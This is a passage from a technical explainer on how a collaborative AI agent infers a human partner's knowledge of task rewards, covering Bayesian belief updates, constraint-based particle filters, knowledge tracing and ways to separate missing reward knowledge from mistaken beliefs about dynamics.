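Adding the logarithm leaves another problem. The left-hand side is the probability of an observation given a state s, but s does not appear on the right-hand side. Taken literally, the formula gives oᵢ the same probability whether the partner knows everything or nothing, so observing oᵢ can't help the agent tell the states apart.

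According to the accompanying text, an observation should be more likely in a state whose comprehension features match the reward in the corresponding hidden Markov model. The simplest way to add this missing dependence is to let each state use its own model, which makes the softmax unnecessary. The probability of the partner's moves in a state with features (1,0) is then their likelihood under the model trained on the 10 alone.

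Neither flaw changes which candidate ranks first, because a larger likelihood always has a larger exponential. An agent that only needs to identify the best-fitting reward can therefore use the rule unchanged. But an agent using RARE must also decide whether an interruption is worthwhile, which requires knowing how much better the top candidate fits than the others.

### A detour as a constraint

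When the partner's view of the reward is a set of weights, the agent can't train a policy for every possible set, because there are infinitely many. Lee and colleagues instead turn each piece of behaviour into a constraint on the weights.

Suppose a partner on a delivery round takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud. Compared with the direct route, the detour has two more actions and one fewer mud crossing. It is at least as good in the partner's view only if

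w_mud ≤ 2 w_action

Both weights are negative in the true reward, so the inequality means that the partner thinks mud is at least as bad as two steps. The true weights, −3 for mud and −1 for an action, satisfy it. If avoiding the mud took four extra steps and the partner went straight through, the agent could also infer that the partner thinks mud is no worse than four steps.

In general, the agent counts how much of each reward feature the chosen route and an alternative route would collect, and requires that

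w · (μ_chosen − μ_alternative) ≥ 0

where w is the list of weights and each μ is a list of discounted feature counts. With three features, this inequality cuts the space of weights in two with a flat plane. Weights on one side, called a half-space, are consistent with the choice, and weights on the other side are not. One route can yield several constraints, one for each alternative that the agent compares it with.

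Lee and colleagues use these constraints in a teaching system, where the robot first takes the detour as a demonstration. The constraint then describes what a person who understood the demonstration should conclude. The robot checks this by asking the person to predict its route on a new map.

When the agent predicts the person's action wrongly, it gains a constraint on the person's own view of the reward. If the person sends the robot through mud that it would have avoided by a two-step detour, the weights consistent with that choice are those that penalize mud no more than two steps. The agent therefore learns the direction of the error as well as that there was one.

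Earlier work by the same researchers treated such constraints as exact, so that anything on the wrong side was impossible. This can't cope with a person who sees the demonstration and then answers as if they hadn't, because the two constraints may leave no weights at all. The newer system replaces the hard boundary with a density, which up to a constant factor is:

- 1, if μ · x ≥ 0 (the consistent side);
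- exp(κ μ · x), if μ · x < 0 (the inconsistent side).

Here x is a hypothesis about the person's weights, scaled to length 1. The symbol μ now stands for a vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the boundary and points into the consistent side. κ controls how fast the density falls as x moves away from the boundary. Whenever new evidence arrives, Lee and colleagues multiply the weight of each sample in their particle filter by this density.

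The density and the noisy-rational rule penalize poor explanations similarly but reward good ones differently. The table shows both for the two-step detour, with the recharge weight kept at 3.5 and the action weight at −1. For illustration, κ is 10 and β is 1. The last column assumes the partner chooses between only two routes.

| Partner's view of the mud | Density, relative to the consistent side | Noisy-rational probability of the detour |
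|---|---|---|
| pleasant, worth +3 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| harmless | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| costs 1 step | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| costs 2 steps | 1 | 0.50 |
| costs 3 steps | 1 | 0.73 |
| costs 10 steps | 1 | 1.00 |

Under the noisy-rational rule, the detour is mild evidence that the partner thinks the penalty for mud is ten steps rather than three, because a partner with that view would take the detour more reliably. The flat part of the density gives both penalties the same value. That seems safer when β is poorly known, but it discards some information. If a partner takes the same two-step detour twenty times without exception, evidence for a high penalty gradually accumulates under the noisy-rational rule, while three steps and ten steps remain equally supported under the density.

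### Moves, tests and questions

So far, most of the evidence has come from moves the partner would have made anyway. Observing them takes no extra time and shows what the partner does under the real conditions of the task. But the agent doesn't choose which moves it sees, and many of them are consistent with several knowledge states. *Applying Probabilistic Models for Knowledge Diagnosis and Educational Game Design* notes another difference from school tests: an action in a game or virtual laboratory may be neither right nor wrong, and one action affects the next. The agent can use a step left in the corridor as evidence only after working out where the partner might be heading.

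A partner's move can also come too late to be useful as evidence. In the Sudoku study, a block placed on the board was final, so Tabrez and colleagues gave the robot an earlier chance to step in. The player put the chosen block in a staging area, worked on a multiplication problem, and then either placed the block on the board or returned it. The staged block showed what the player intended while there was still time to change it.

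A test lets the agent pick the situation. To separate (0,1) from (1,1) in the corridor, the agent could ask where the partner would go if the right-hand end were closed. A partner who knows about the 10 would choose left with probability 0.9, and a partner who doesn't would choose it with probability 0.5. The agent can use the observation model it already has, because a test answer is an action in an imagined task. A wrong answer also does the team no harm, apart from the time the test takes.

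Some tests also teach the partner. Brückner and Nioche (2020), in *[Re] Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning*, describe a teaching system with three kinds of activity: showing an example, giving a quiz, and asking a question and then revealing the answer. The quiz only measures what the student knows, while the question with feedback may also change it. An agent that reveals the answer has to account for both the partner's response and any learning that follows, or its estimate will describe what the partner knew before the test.

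A partner may find it easier to choose correctly between two complete routes than to draw one, but the choice yields less detail. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when people chose very unreliably, and that demonstrations became the more informative format as people became more reliable. This held even when β was the same for both formats, so the best format for a confused beginner may be a poor one for an expert.

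The agent can skip the simulation by asking the partner directly what earns or loses points and comparing the answer with the true reward. But this can take many questions, and *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) warns of the same problem in identifying one user's model among many candidates. With comprehension features, one yes-or-no question per component would be enough if people answered perfectly, but 20 questions for 20 components is still a lot to ask of someone in the middle of a task.

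A direct question can also give away the answer. Asking "Do you know about the 100 on the right?" informs a partner who didn't know about it and moves them from (1,0) to (1,1). Sanneman and Shah propose avoiding this with a free-response format, in which people describe in their own words what they think the robot takes into account. Their feature-list test reduces the problem by including some features that the robot doesn't use.

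Sanneman and Shah also propose behavioural tests, in which the person either chooses between routes or produces the best route they can. They score a route the person produces as 1 minus the ratio of its regret to the best possible reward. They score free responses by comparing the person's list of facts with the true list, dividing the number of facts on both lists by the number of distinct facts on either.

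A partner's description and route can get very different scores. In the corridor, the true facts are that r1 exists, that r2 exists and that r2 is larger. A partner who names only r1 and one who names only r2 each score one third for their description. But the partner who knows only r1 walks left and scores 0.1 for the route, while the one who knows only r2 walks right and scores 1. The route therefore shows whether the components missing from a partner's description matter in that task.

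Asking people how well they understand is less useful than either. Lee and colleagues compared teaching with and without tests and remedial lessons, with 68 people in each condition. People who received the full programme had lower regret when predicting the robot's route than those who saw only demonstrations (0.24 against 0.42). People's ratings of their own understanding carried some information, since they were higher for the easier of the two tasks, but they did not differ significantly between the conditions.

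An agent can still use what people say about their knowledge if it also has an observation model for their answers. Suppose 95% of partners who know about the 100 say so when asked, and 20% of those who don't know also say yes, out of politeness or because they misheard. A yes then favours knowledge by less than 5 to 1. If the partner says yes and steps left anyway, the combined evidence favours (1,0) over (1,1) by about 1.9 to 1, assuming the partner learned nothing from the question.

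## Updating the estimate as the partner acts and learns

To turn likelihoods into a belief, the agent also needs a probability for each knowledge state before the partner moves. It must repeat the calculation after every move, and the partner may have learned something between moves.

A POMDP agent handles this in two steps. In the prediction step, it works out where each possible state could lead. In the correction step, it compares those predictions with what it sees. (Lecturers at the University of Washington call these the dynamics update and the measurement correction.) As one formula:

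b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

Here b is the old belief, b′ is the new one, a is the agent's latest action and o is what it observes afterwards. The sum over every way of reaching state s′ is the prediction, and the factor in front of it is the correction. Dividing the results by their total makes them add up to 1.

### Two left steps in the corridor

Suppose the agent has no information about what its partner knows and gives each of the four knowledge states a probability of 0.25. The partner stands in cell 3, and the agent waits. The partner's moves are part of the transition function, so the prediction step splits each knowledge state's probability between cell 2 and cell 4. A partner in state (1,0) moves left with probability 0.9, which puts 0.225 on cell 2 and 0.025 on cell 4.

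| Knowledge state (r1, r2) | Starting belief | Predicted, partner in cell 2 | Predicted, partner in cell 4 | Belief after one left step | Belief after two left steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.3125 | 0.231 |
| (1,0) | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.5625 | 0.750 |
| (0,1) | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.225 | 0.0625 | 0.009 |
| (1,1) | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.225 | 0.0625 | 0.009 |

The agent then sees the partner in cell 2, discards its predictions for cell 4, and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.4, which is the probability it had given to a left step before seeing one. It now gives another left step a probability of 0.675.

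Because the cell is always visible, the agent can update its belief simply by multiplying the probability of each knowledge state by the probability of the observed move given that state, then rescaling. Doing this for two moves in turn gives the same belief as scoring them together, so the agent can discard the moves and keep only the four probabilities.

The starting belief still matters after two steps. If the partner had attended a briefing, the agent might start with 0.9 on (1,1) and split the rest equally. Two left steps would then raise (1,0) to about 0.60 instead of 0.75, and lower (1,1) to 0.20.

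An agent that isn't sure how often its partner makes mistakes can include the error rate in its belief too. *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) makes a similar argument that a robot learning from a person should hold a belief over several teaching strategies instead of assuming one. Suppose the corridor partner's error rate is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. Two left steps favour (1,0) over (1,1) by 81 to 1 if the agent assumes 10%. If it averages over the two rates separately at each step, the odds are 16 to 1. They fall to 13 to 1 if it treats the rate as unknown but the same for both steps, which is more realistic for one person over a short period.

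### When the agent tells the partner something

So far the partner's knowledge has stayed fixed. Now suppose that after the first left step the agent announces the reward of 100 on the right, and the partner understands the announcement with probability 0.8. The announcement is an action, so we account for its effect in the prediction step. It moves 80% of the probability of (0,0) to (0,1) and 80% of the probability of (1,0) to (1,1). No probability leaves the other two states, since a partner in either of them already knows about r2.

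| Knowledge state | After one left step | After the announcement | If the partner then steps left | If the partner then steps right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.3125 | 0.0625 | 0.145 | 0.040 |
| (1,0) | 0.5625 | 0.1125 | 0.471 | 0.014 |
| (0,1) | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 0.145 | 0.358 |
| (1,1) | 0.0625 | 0.5125 | 0.238 | 0.588 |

The probability that the partner knows about the 100 rises from 0.125 to 0.825 before the partner has done anything in response. A step to the right would then raise it to about 0.95, and another step to the left would cut it to 0.38. (By then the partner would be at the left-hand end, so the lower estimate would only help if they played again.)

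In RARE, Tabrez and colleagues assume that every announcement succeeds, which amounts to replacing 0.8 with 1. After the announcement, the agent would assign probability 0.375 to (0,1), 0.625 to (1,1) and zero to the other two states. If the partner then stepped left, the agent would learn nothing, because the two remaining states make that step equally unlikely. It would have to attribute the step to carelessness, however often the partner repeated it in later games.

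A partner might not hear the announcement, or might not believe it. They might also mistake "100" for "10", which a true-or-false feature can't record. A single probability of success doesn't distinguish between these failures, but it keeps the possibility of failure in the model, so the partner's next move can be evidence of whether the message got through.

An agent can also misjudge a partner who learns if it scores the partner's whole sequence of moves against one fixed reward at a time, as RARE's hidden Markov models do. Suppose the partner steps left, hears the announcement and steps right. Scored as a single sequence, these two moves have a probability of 0.25 under (0,0) and 0.09 under each of the other three states. The best-fitting simulated partner is therefore one who knows nothing, even though the obvious reading is that the partner listened and turned round. The step-by-step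 update gives (0,0) only 0.04, because it allows the partner's knowledge to change between moves.

At each step, the agent can either update its current belief using only the new move, or return to its original belief and update it using all the moves so far. It shouldn't combine the two methods. If it updated its belief on the first move, and then updated the result using the likelihood of the first two moves together, it would count the first move twice. Two left steps would then favour (1,0) over (1,1) by 729 to 1 instead of 81 to 1.

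### Learning from what the robot does

A partner can also learn by seeing how a round turns out, without hearing anything from the agent. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) models this with a person and a robot who clear a table over several rounds. The person puts cups in a blue bin and the robot carries two bottles to a red one. The robot doesn't know where a third, green bin stands, so it may push that bin into the blue one and knock the blue one off the table. It also can't lift the farther bottle while there is water in it. The person doesn't know about either limitation at first.

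The team's reward is the number of objects in the bins at the end of the round:

| Robot's action | Person clears the cups | Person also moves a bin | Person also moves a bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| fetches the closest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| fetches both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The robot acts first, and its action fixes the row of the table. The person then picks the column that looks best in her own version of the table, which may be wrong. At the start she sees no reason to do more than clear the cups. After the round, she has a probability α of learning the true values in the row the robot played, and otherwise she learns nothing. If she has watched the blue bin fall, she will probably move it next time, but she still has no reason to empty the bottle.

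In the hardest version of the model, the robot can't see whether she has learned. It can still calculate the probability for each row exactly:

1. Before the robot plays a row for the first time, the probability that she knows it is 0.
2. Once the robot has played the row, the probability is α.
3. The next time the robot plays that row, her response settles whether she had learned it. If she gives the best response, the probability becomes 1.
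4. If she gives any other response, she can't have known the row, so the probability drops to 0. She then sees the outcome again and has another chance to learn, which gives 0 + (1 − 0) × α = α.

The estimate is the same after ten wrong responses as after one, because each failure removes the credit from earlier rounds and the latest round adds α back.

This means each row has only three possible values, which Nikolaidis and colleagues write as 0, ψ and 1. The value ψ means that the robot has played the row but doesn't know whether the person has learned it. With m rows there are 3ᵐ combinations, or 59,049 for ten rows. Each combination is a complete belief over the 1,024 knowledge states that ten true-or-false features would give. There are normally infinitely many such beliefs, but only these 59,049 can arise here, so the robot can treat each one as an ordinary visible state and plan with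 an MDP.

The three values rest on different assumptions. The estimate returns to exactly α only if a person who knows a row never makes a mistake on it, because otherwise a wrong response wouldn't prove that she hadn't learned it. The estimate jumps to 1 only if nobody finds the best response by luck, and it stays at 1 only if the person never forgets. The robot also has to know α, and watching one row must not teach the person anything about another.

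When Nikolaidis and colleagues tried the model, three of eleven participants broke the rule about luck. They emptied the bottle in the first round, before the robot had ever failed to lift it, because they had time. A person who does this prevents the failure that would have shown her why emptying the bottle was necessary. The robot may nevertheless mark the row as known by setting it to 1. If she is in a hurry in a later round and leaves the water in, the row stays at 1 because the model never lowers it.

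The learning rate, α, was also too high. The researchers had set it to 0.9, but only 73% of the participants had learned to empty the bottle by the second round, even though the experimenter told them that the robot had exceeded its torque limits and briefly explained what torque was. Nikolaidis and colleagues expect α to depend on the task and the participants.

### Guesses, slips and forgetting

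Designers of tutoring software have long had to deal with pupils who guess. Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*, introduced the model now known as Bayesian knowledge tracing, which treats each skill as a hidden feature that the student either has or lacks. Its parameters line up closely with those of the table-clearing model:

| Probability of … | Table-clearing model | Standard Bayesian knowledge tracing |
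|---|---|---|
| knowing at the start | 0 | one value per skill |
| learning at each opportunity | α | learn |
| a correct response without knowing | 0 | guess |
| a wrong response despite knowing | 0 | slip |
| forgetting | 0 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the student has the skill, a wrong response changes it to

q = (p × slip) / (p × slip + (1 − p) × (1 − guess))

and the chance to learn then raises it to q + (1 − q) × learn. A correct response works the same way, with 1 − slip in place of slip and guess in place of 1 − guess. This is the POMDP update again, with the correction first and the prediction second.

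For example, an agent might think a Sudoku player is equally likely to know or not know the rule about touching, with slip set to 0.1, guess to 0.25 and learn to 0.1. If she breaks the rule when given the chance, the estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.12, then rises to 0.21 because she may have learned from the mistake. If she follows the rule, the estimate rises to 0.80. A single good move doesn't raise the estimate to 1, because a player who has never heard of the rule will often obey it by accident.

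Oddly, adding slips to the table-clearing model can make the agent more confident that the person knows the row each time she gets it wrong. With a learning rate of 0.9, and the same slip and guess rates as before, the estimate after the first round is 0.90. It rises to 0.955 after a wrong response and another chance to learn, and to 0.974 after a second round of both. A wrong response could be a slip, so it doesn't rule out that she knows the row, and the learning rate is so high that the next chance to learn raises the estimate by more than the wrong response lowered it.

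In general, a wrong response lowers the estimate only if the estimate was already above

learn × (1 − guess) / (1 − guess − slip)

For the Sudoku player this threshold is about 0.12, and a long run of errors would lower the estimate towards it. With a learning rate of 0.9 the threshold is 1.04, which is higher than any probability, so every error raises the estimate. With no slips the threshold equals the learning rate, and the estimate reaches it after a single error, as in the table-clearing model. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* uses a similar fixed-point analysis to find the range of parameter values for which the model behaves as its users want. A modeller who adds slips to a learning model should check that the chosen values fall in that range.

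Tutoring systems can estimate these values from past data. The software library *pyBKT* (2021), for example, fits the learn, guess and slip parameters to logs of students' answers. A robot with a new partner has no such log, and if it is coaching on a new task, there may be no data from earlier partners either.

The tutoring model also fits reward components less well than it fits school skills. *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (2022) explains that modellers often assume students acquire skills independently and give each skill its own hidden Markov model. In the corridor, however, one step is evidence about both rewards. If the partner's first move is to the right, the full update gives a probability of 0.042 to (1,0), where the partner knows r1 but not r2. This is the state that most needs an explanation. An agent that kept separate estimates would put the probability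 that the partner knows r1 at 0.417 and the probability that it does not know r2 at 0.25. Multiplying them gives (1,0) a probability of 0.104, which is two and a half times too high. Separate estimates save a lot of memory when there are 20 components, but they do not record which combinations the evidence has ruled out.

Forgetting is another transition, from knowing to not knowing. The survey *Knowledge Tracing* (2022) notes that the standard model sets the probability of forgetting to zero, whereas *StanBKT* (2026) includes it as a fifth parameter. In a longer version of the corridor task, suppose the partner had a 5% chance of forgetting about the 100 at each step. With no further evidence, the estimate of 0.825 after the announcement would fall to 0.49 after ten steps. An agent that had told its partner something important an hour ago would then have a reason to check whether the partner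 still remembered it.

The forgetting rate is hard to estimate. A partner who responds correctly and then incorrectly may have forgotten, but may also have guessed the first time or slipped the second. *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) points out that researchers usually add forgetting to improve a model's fit and rarely test whether the data can recover the rate. The paper reports that recovery was exact under designed conditions but failed on observational data. A rate fitted only to a partner's observed behaviour may therefore not measure forgetting.

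There is little direct evidence on how quickly people forget a robot's rewards. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) retested 30 people 24 to 36 hours after they had learned a robot's policy. The group with ordinary tests did slightly worse than the day before, and the two groups that had also explained their answers did slightly better, but the differences weren't statistically significant. For a task that lasts twenty minutes, setting the forgetting rate to zero is probably a smaller mistake than assuming that every announcement succeeds.

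### A particle filter for the partner's weights

In the particle filter that Lee and colleagues use for the delivery task, each particle is one possible set of weights for mud, recharging and actions, along with a number for how strongly the agent believes in it. (To avoid two meanings of "weight", that second number is the particle's "share" here.) The filter works as follows:

1. Draw the particles from a starting distribution, which reflects the assumption that people already expect each action to carry a penalty.
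2. After each demonstration or test answer, multiply every particle's share by the constraint density, which is flat on the consistent side of the boundary and falls away on the other.
3. If the total of the shares is now below a threshold, reset the filter.
4. Divide the shares by their total, so that they add up to 1, and compute the effective sample size, 1 / Σ(share²).
5. If that number is below a second threshold, resample.

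The effective sample size measures how many particles still carry significant weight. If the four knowledge states in the corridor were particles, it would be 4 for the starting belief, about 2.4 after one left step and 1.6 after two. A filter with 1,000 particles and an effective sample size of 5 suffers from sample degeneracy, meaning that it uses nearly all its computation on hypotheses with very little weight and represents the plausible region very coarsely.

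To resample, the agent draws a new set of particles with probabilities equal to their current shares. Likely hypotheses get several copies and unlikely ones tend to disappear. Copying alone would add no new hypotheses, so the agent also adds a little random noise to the copies, as Lee, Simmons and Admoni explain in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency (Supplementary Material)*. Their resampling method, KLD-resampling, can also change the number of particles, using enough to keep the estimated approximation error within a chosen bound.

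Huang and colleagues' earlier model keeps the same set of hypotheses and changes only their relative probabilities. A fixed set can end up with no hypothesis that fits the evidence. Suppose the hypotheses differ only in the mud penalty, which can be 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 or 10 steps. One test answer implies a penalty of at least 2 and another implies at most 4, so only 2.5 fits both. Then the partner takes a six-step detour around two patches of mud, which implies a penalty of at least 3 per patch and rules out 2.5 as well. If the agent had resampled after the second answer, it might have particles at 2.2, 2.7, 3.1 and 3.6, and the detour would make the last two more likely.

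A finer fixed set would also solve this, but the filter adds detail only around the weights that the evidence supports. The corridor needs no resampling because the estimate already covers all four possible knowledge states. Working out the best route for every new particle would take too long during a lesson, so Lee and colleagues solved the task in advance for 2,500 fixed sets of weights and matched each particle to the nearest one when they needed its behaviour.

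Resampling too often is also a problem, because after several rounds all the particles may be close together. The filter can then no longer track the partner if their view of the reward differs from the views those particles represent. Lee and colleagues resample only when the effective sample size falls below its threshold, which reduces this risk but doesn't rule it out.

#### A density in place of a likelihood

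The standard filter, as lecturers at the University of Utah teach it, multiplies each particle's share by the likelihood of the evidence given the particle, p(y | x). Lee and colleagues multiply by p(x | y), the density of the particle given the constraint. The conditional is the wrong way round for Bayes' rule, but here it works. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | x) = p(x | y) × p(y) / p(x)

If p(x) is uniform over the sphere of possible weights, it is the same for every particle, and so is p(y). Both cancel when the agent divides the shares by their total, so the density has the same effect as a likelihood. If p(x) were uneven, using the density in place of the likelihood would give wrong results, because the agent would count its initial assumptions again with every new constraint. In this filter, the starting particles contain the initial assumptions, and the density is based on a uniform p(x).

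The reset depends on the total before the agent divides by it, so constants that cancel in the division still matter. The agent also has to begin each round with shares that add up to 1. Otherwise the total would shrink with each new piece of evidence, and the filter would eventually reset even if all the partner's actions agreed with the belief.

#### Lessons and answers

The filter applies the same multiplication after a demonstration as after a test. As Narayan notes in a restatement of the method, a constraint from a demonstration is what the agent expects the learner to have picked up, while a constraint from a test is what the learner has shown. In a POMDP, the demonstration would belong in the prediction step because it changes the partner's view, and the test answer would belong in the correction step.

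In the corridor example, the announcement of r2 moved probability between states and raised the chance that the partner knew about r2 from 0.125 to 0.825. If the agent had instead treated the announcement as evidence about what the partner already knew, multiplying the probabilities of states with r2 by 0.8 and those without it by 0.2, the chance would have risen to only 0.36. Multiplication can strengthen a hypothesis that was already plausible, but it doesn't represent the partner changing from one hypothesis to another.

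Lee and colleagues start with widely spread particles, so many usually satisfy a new constraint and the difference is smaller. A filter can also include proper transitions, as in the Utah version, where the agent draws a successor for every particle before looking at the evidence. With 1,000 particles distributed like the corridor belief after one left step, about 562 would be in state (1,0), and announcing r2 would move around 450 of those to (1,1).

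*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) takes this further by using a transition model to generate the next hypotheses from the current ones. If a person has steered a robot to open an oven, the next set of possible goals might include putting food in it. A coaching agent could similarly add to its hypotheses any misunderstandings that its own explanation might have caused.

#### Starting again after a surprise

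The filter deliberately gives each constraint little weight. Lee and colleagues set κ, which controls how fast the density falls, to 2. A particle as far as possible from the consistent side then keeps about 14% of the weight a consistent one gets, so a single constraint can change the odds between two particles by a factor of 7.4 at most. If 99% of the belief were in the wrong place, it would take three answers with this maximum effect to move most of it to the right place. If resampling had left no particles near the partner's real view, more answers would help only as fast as random noise moved particles towards it.

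The reset deals with this case. If the total in step 3 is low, hardly any particle is consistent with the latest answer, so the agent draws new particles from the density for that answer alone and adds them to the filter. These new particles carry nothing over from earlier lessons. After a surprising answer about mud, they can represent almost any view about recharging, including views that the partner's earlier tests had made unlikely.

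Lee and colleagues took the idea of resetting the filter from robot navigation, where it solves the "kidnapped robot" problem. In that problem, someone picks up a robot and puts it down elsewhere, and the robot remains confident in a position estimate that is now wrong. The robot's position has changed, but a partner who gives a surprising answer may never have held the view that the agent attributed to them, or may have clicked on the wrong square. The filter resets in either case.

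## Telling missing reward knowledge from other causes of error

In the corridor, a partner who knows only about the reward of 100, state (0,1), moves right as reliably as a partner who knows about both rewards, state (1,1). Every sequence of moves is equally likely from either state, so the odds between the two never change from the agent's starting belief. If the agent starts with equal probabilities for all four knowledge states, each of these two has a probability of 0.43 after two steps to the right, and almost exactly 0.5 after a hundred more games.

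The gap in the partner's knowledge doesn't lower the team's reward while the 100 is there. If someone removes the 100 before the next game and tells the partner, a partner in (1,1) walks left and nearly always collects the 10. A partner in (0,1) then knows of no reward at either end, so they reach the 10 half the time and the team averages 5. The partner's moves in that game would also help show which state they were in, since two left steps favour (1,1) by about 3 to 1 and a single right step favours (0,1) by 5 to 1. An agent that expects the 100 to disappear would do better to ask beforehand where the partner would go without it.

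The same limit applies to rewards in general. An observer can't identify someone's true reward by watching them in a single fixed environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) compares this with watching them in several environments that the observer chooses. If the observer can choose any transition function on the same states and actions, a small number of experiments recovers the reward as fully as is theoretically possible. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), two environments with different transitions or discount factors are typically enough when the person follows the noisy-rational rule.

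But the environments have to differ in a way that affects the choice. Adding a few cells to the right of the corridor changes the transitions, but both partners still go right. With a discount factor of 0.99, a partner who knew about both rewards would prefer the 10 only if the right-hand end were at least 230 steps farther away than the left-hand end.

(Strictly, noisy-rational partners differ slightly even in the original corridor. One who has strayed into cell 2 is a little more likely to carry on left if they know there is a 10 waiting. A theorem can use such differences because it assumes that the observer knows every choice probability exactly, but an agent that sees only a few moves can't.)

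### When the reward isn't the problem

Some partners know the whole reward and still choose badly. Tabrez and colleagues exclude them from RARE by assuming that people plan soundly and choose badly only because they have the wrong reward. For SPEAR, they also assume that the person has an accurate model of the dynamics, meaning how actions change the state. An evacuee who avoids the best exit because she wrongly thinks the door is locked would break this assumption. If she already knows about every fire in the building, telling her about them won't send her to that door.

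We can add such a partner to the corridor as a fifth hypothesis. This partner knows about both rewards but thinks the right side is blocked, so it steps left with probability 0.9 to collect the reward of 10. The table compares the agent's beliefs after two left steps, with and without the fifth hypothesis, starting from equal probabilities in each case.

| Hypothesis | Probability of two left steps | Belief with four hypotheses | Belief with five |
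|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.25 | 0.231 | 0.132 |
| (1,0) | 0.81 | 0.750 | 0.429 |
| (0,1) | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| (1,1), thinks the right side is open | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| (1,1), thinks the right side is blocked | 0.81 | not included | 0.429 |
| **Total for "does not know about the 100"** | | **0.98** | **0.56** |

The partner's moves are the same in both columns. The agent was nearly certain in the first column only because its list of hypotheses left out the other good explanation. Seeing more left steps wouldn't help the agent choose between the two leading hypotheses, since both predict those steps equally well, so the result depends heavily on the starting belief. If the agent had given the blocked hypothesis a probability of 1% instead of 20%, it would still be 95% sure that the partner didn't know about the 100.

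Announcing the 100 would not help a partner who thinks the way is blocked, because they already know about the 100, but the agent could still learn from their response. Suppose the agent announces it after the first left step, and a partner who didn't know about the 100 would understand the announcement with probability 0.8. If the partner then steps left again, the probability that they think the way is blocked rises from 0.36 to 0.70.

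The partner may even be right about the obstacle. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists handle choices that look random by assuming that the person sees part of the state that the researcher doesn't. A partner who turns away from the 100 may likewise have seen a closed door outside the agent's view.

A false belief about the dynamics can also look like a false belief about the reward. Carla, who imagined a trap with a penalty of 200 in cell 4, makes the same moves as someone who thinks cell 4 is walled off. Raising the right-hand reward to 1,000 and telling both partners would distinguish the two beliefs, because Carla would cross cell 4 despite the penalty, while the other partner would still think the way was blocked.

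Poor planning is harder to separate from missing knowledge. A Sudoku player may know both rules and place a block legally, without noticing that it leaves no legal colour for a cell two rows later. Participants in the RARE study had heard both rules, so poor planning could have caused some of their losing moves. RARE's message might also help a player who knows the rules, because it identifies the move and the failure it leads to as well as the rule. Better play after the message therefore doesn't confirm that the player was missing the rule.

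### Wrong beliefs about what actions do

Unlike RARE, the model in Reddy, Dragan and Levine's *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) treats the person's beliefs about the dynamics, which may be wrong, as the hidden variable. They hold the reward fixed by using training tasks whose rewards they know, and they assume that the person's beliefs about the dynamics don't change during the task. Their algorithm searches for the dynamics that make the person's actions most probable.

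Even when the reward is known, several sets of beliefs usually fit a person's behaviour. If the only training task is to reach a particular cell, any action can be explained by a belief that every action leads straight there. Reddy and colleagues therefore collect behaviour on several tasks with different targets, which no single belief of this kind can explain. They also try restricting the person's expectations to outcomes that some real action could produce. A person might then think that the left button moves them right, but not that it carries them across the map. In simulated grid worlds, more tasks made the estimates more accurate, and the restriction helped when the false beliefs were close to the real dynamics.

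They then tested the method on 12 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game where players fire thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Each of the nine tasks had a different landing site. The dynamics that best explained people's play had a slower game speed than the real game, which fits the impression that players underestimated gravity.

To help a player, the system inferred where the player expected a key press to take the craft, then chose the action that would take it there. With this help, people succeeded in landing significantly more often and crashed significantly less.

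The players' own ratings suggest that they already knew crashing was bad, so a reward coach would have had little to offer them. On a scale from 1 to 7, unassisted players gave an average of 6.42 to the statement that they understood how to complete the task, and 1.17 to the statement that they didn't crash.

It is less clear that the real players held false beliefs about physics. Researchers can check a simulated player's fitted beliefs against the true ones, but they can't do this for a real player. Someone with slow reactions might also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues mention that a person could know the real dynamics perfectly but plan with a simpler version because the full one is too demanding. Their assistance could help either kind of player, but a lesson on gravity would help only a player who had gravity wrong.

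### Forgetting and not having seen

A partner may also have known something and forgotten it. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a user who plans well but has a faulty memory. The assistant does not know how quickly the user forgets or what the user currently remembers. The reward, the dynamics and the general form of the forgetting process are fixed in advance.

Their test task is a T-shaped maze. The user can go down to a room to look at an object, and must then walk to whichever arm of the T contains the same object. At each step, every stored sighting of the object has a probability θ of vanishing from memory. Each value of θ leads to a recognisable style of behaviour:

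- with θ = 0, the user looks once and goes straight to the correct arm;
- with θ = 0.4, the user stays to look several times before leaving;
- with θ = 0.7, the user sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check;
- with θ = 1, the user doesn't bother to look and guesses.

The inference uses a nested particle filter. Each outer particle is a possible value of θ and has its own inner particles, which represent what a user with that value might currently remember. For each observed action, the filter simulates forgetting, computes what the user would then believe, and reweights the particles by how probable the action was.

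After 100 steps, the estimate of θ was off by less than 0.01 on average, and 90% of the initial error was gone by step 45. In one run where the true θ was 0.4, the filter took a while to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6 because the two values produce similar actions.

Zhu and colleagues also trained an assistant to act on these estimates. It rarely intervened with users who had good memories, reminded moderately forgetful users of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful users which way to go. All the users were simulated with the same model that the filter used to interpret their behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that θ can be recovered from behaviour the model generates, but it doesn't show that people forget in this way.

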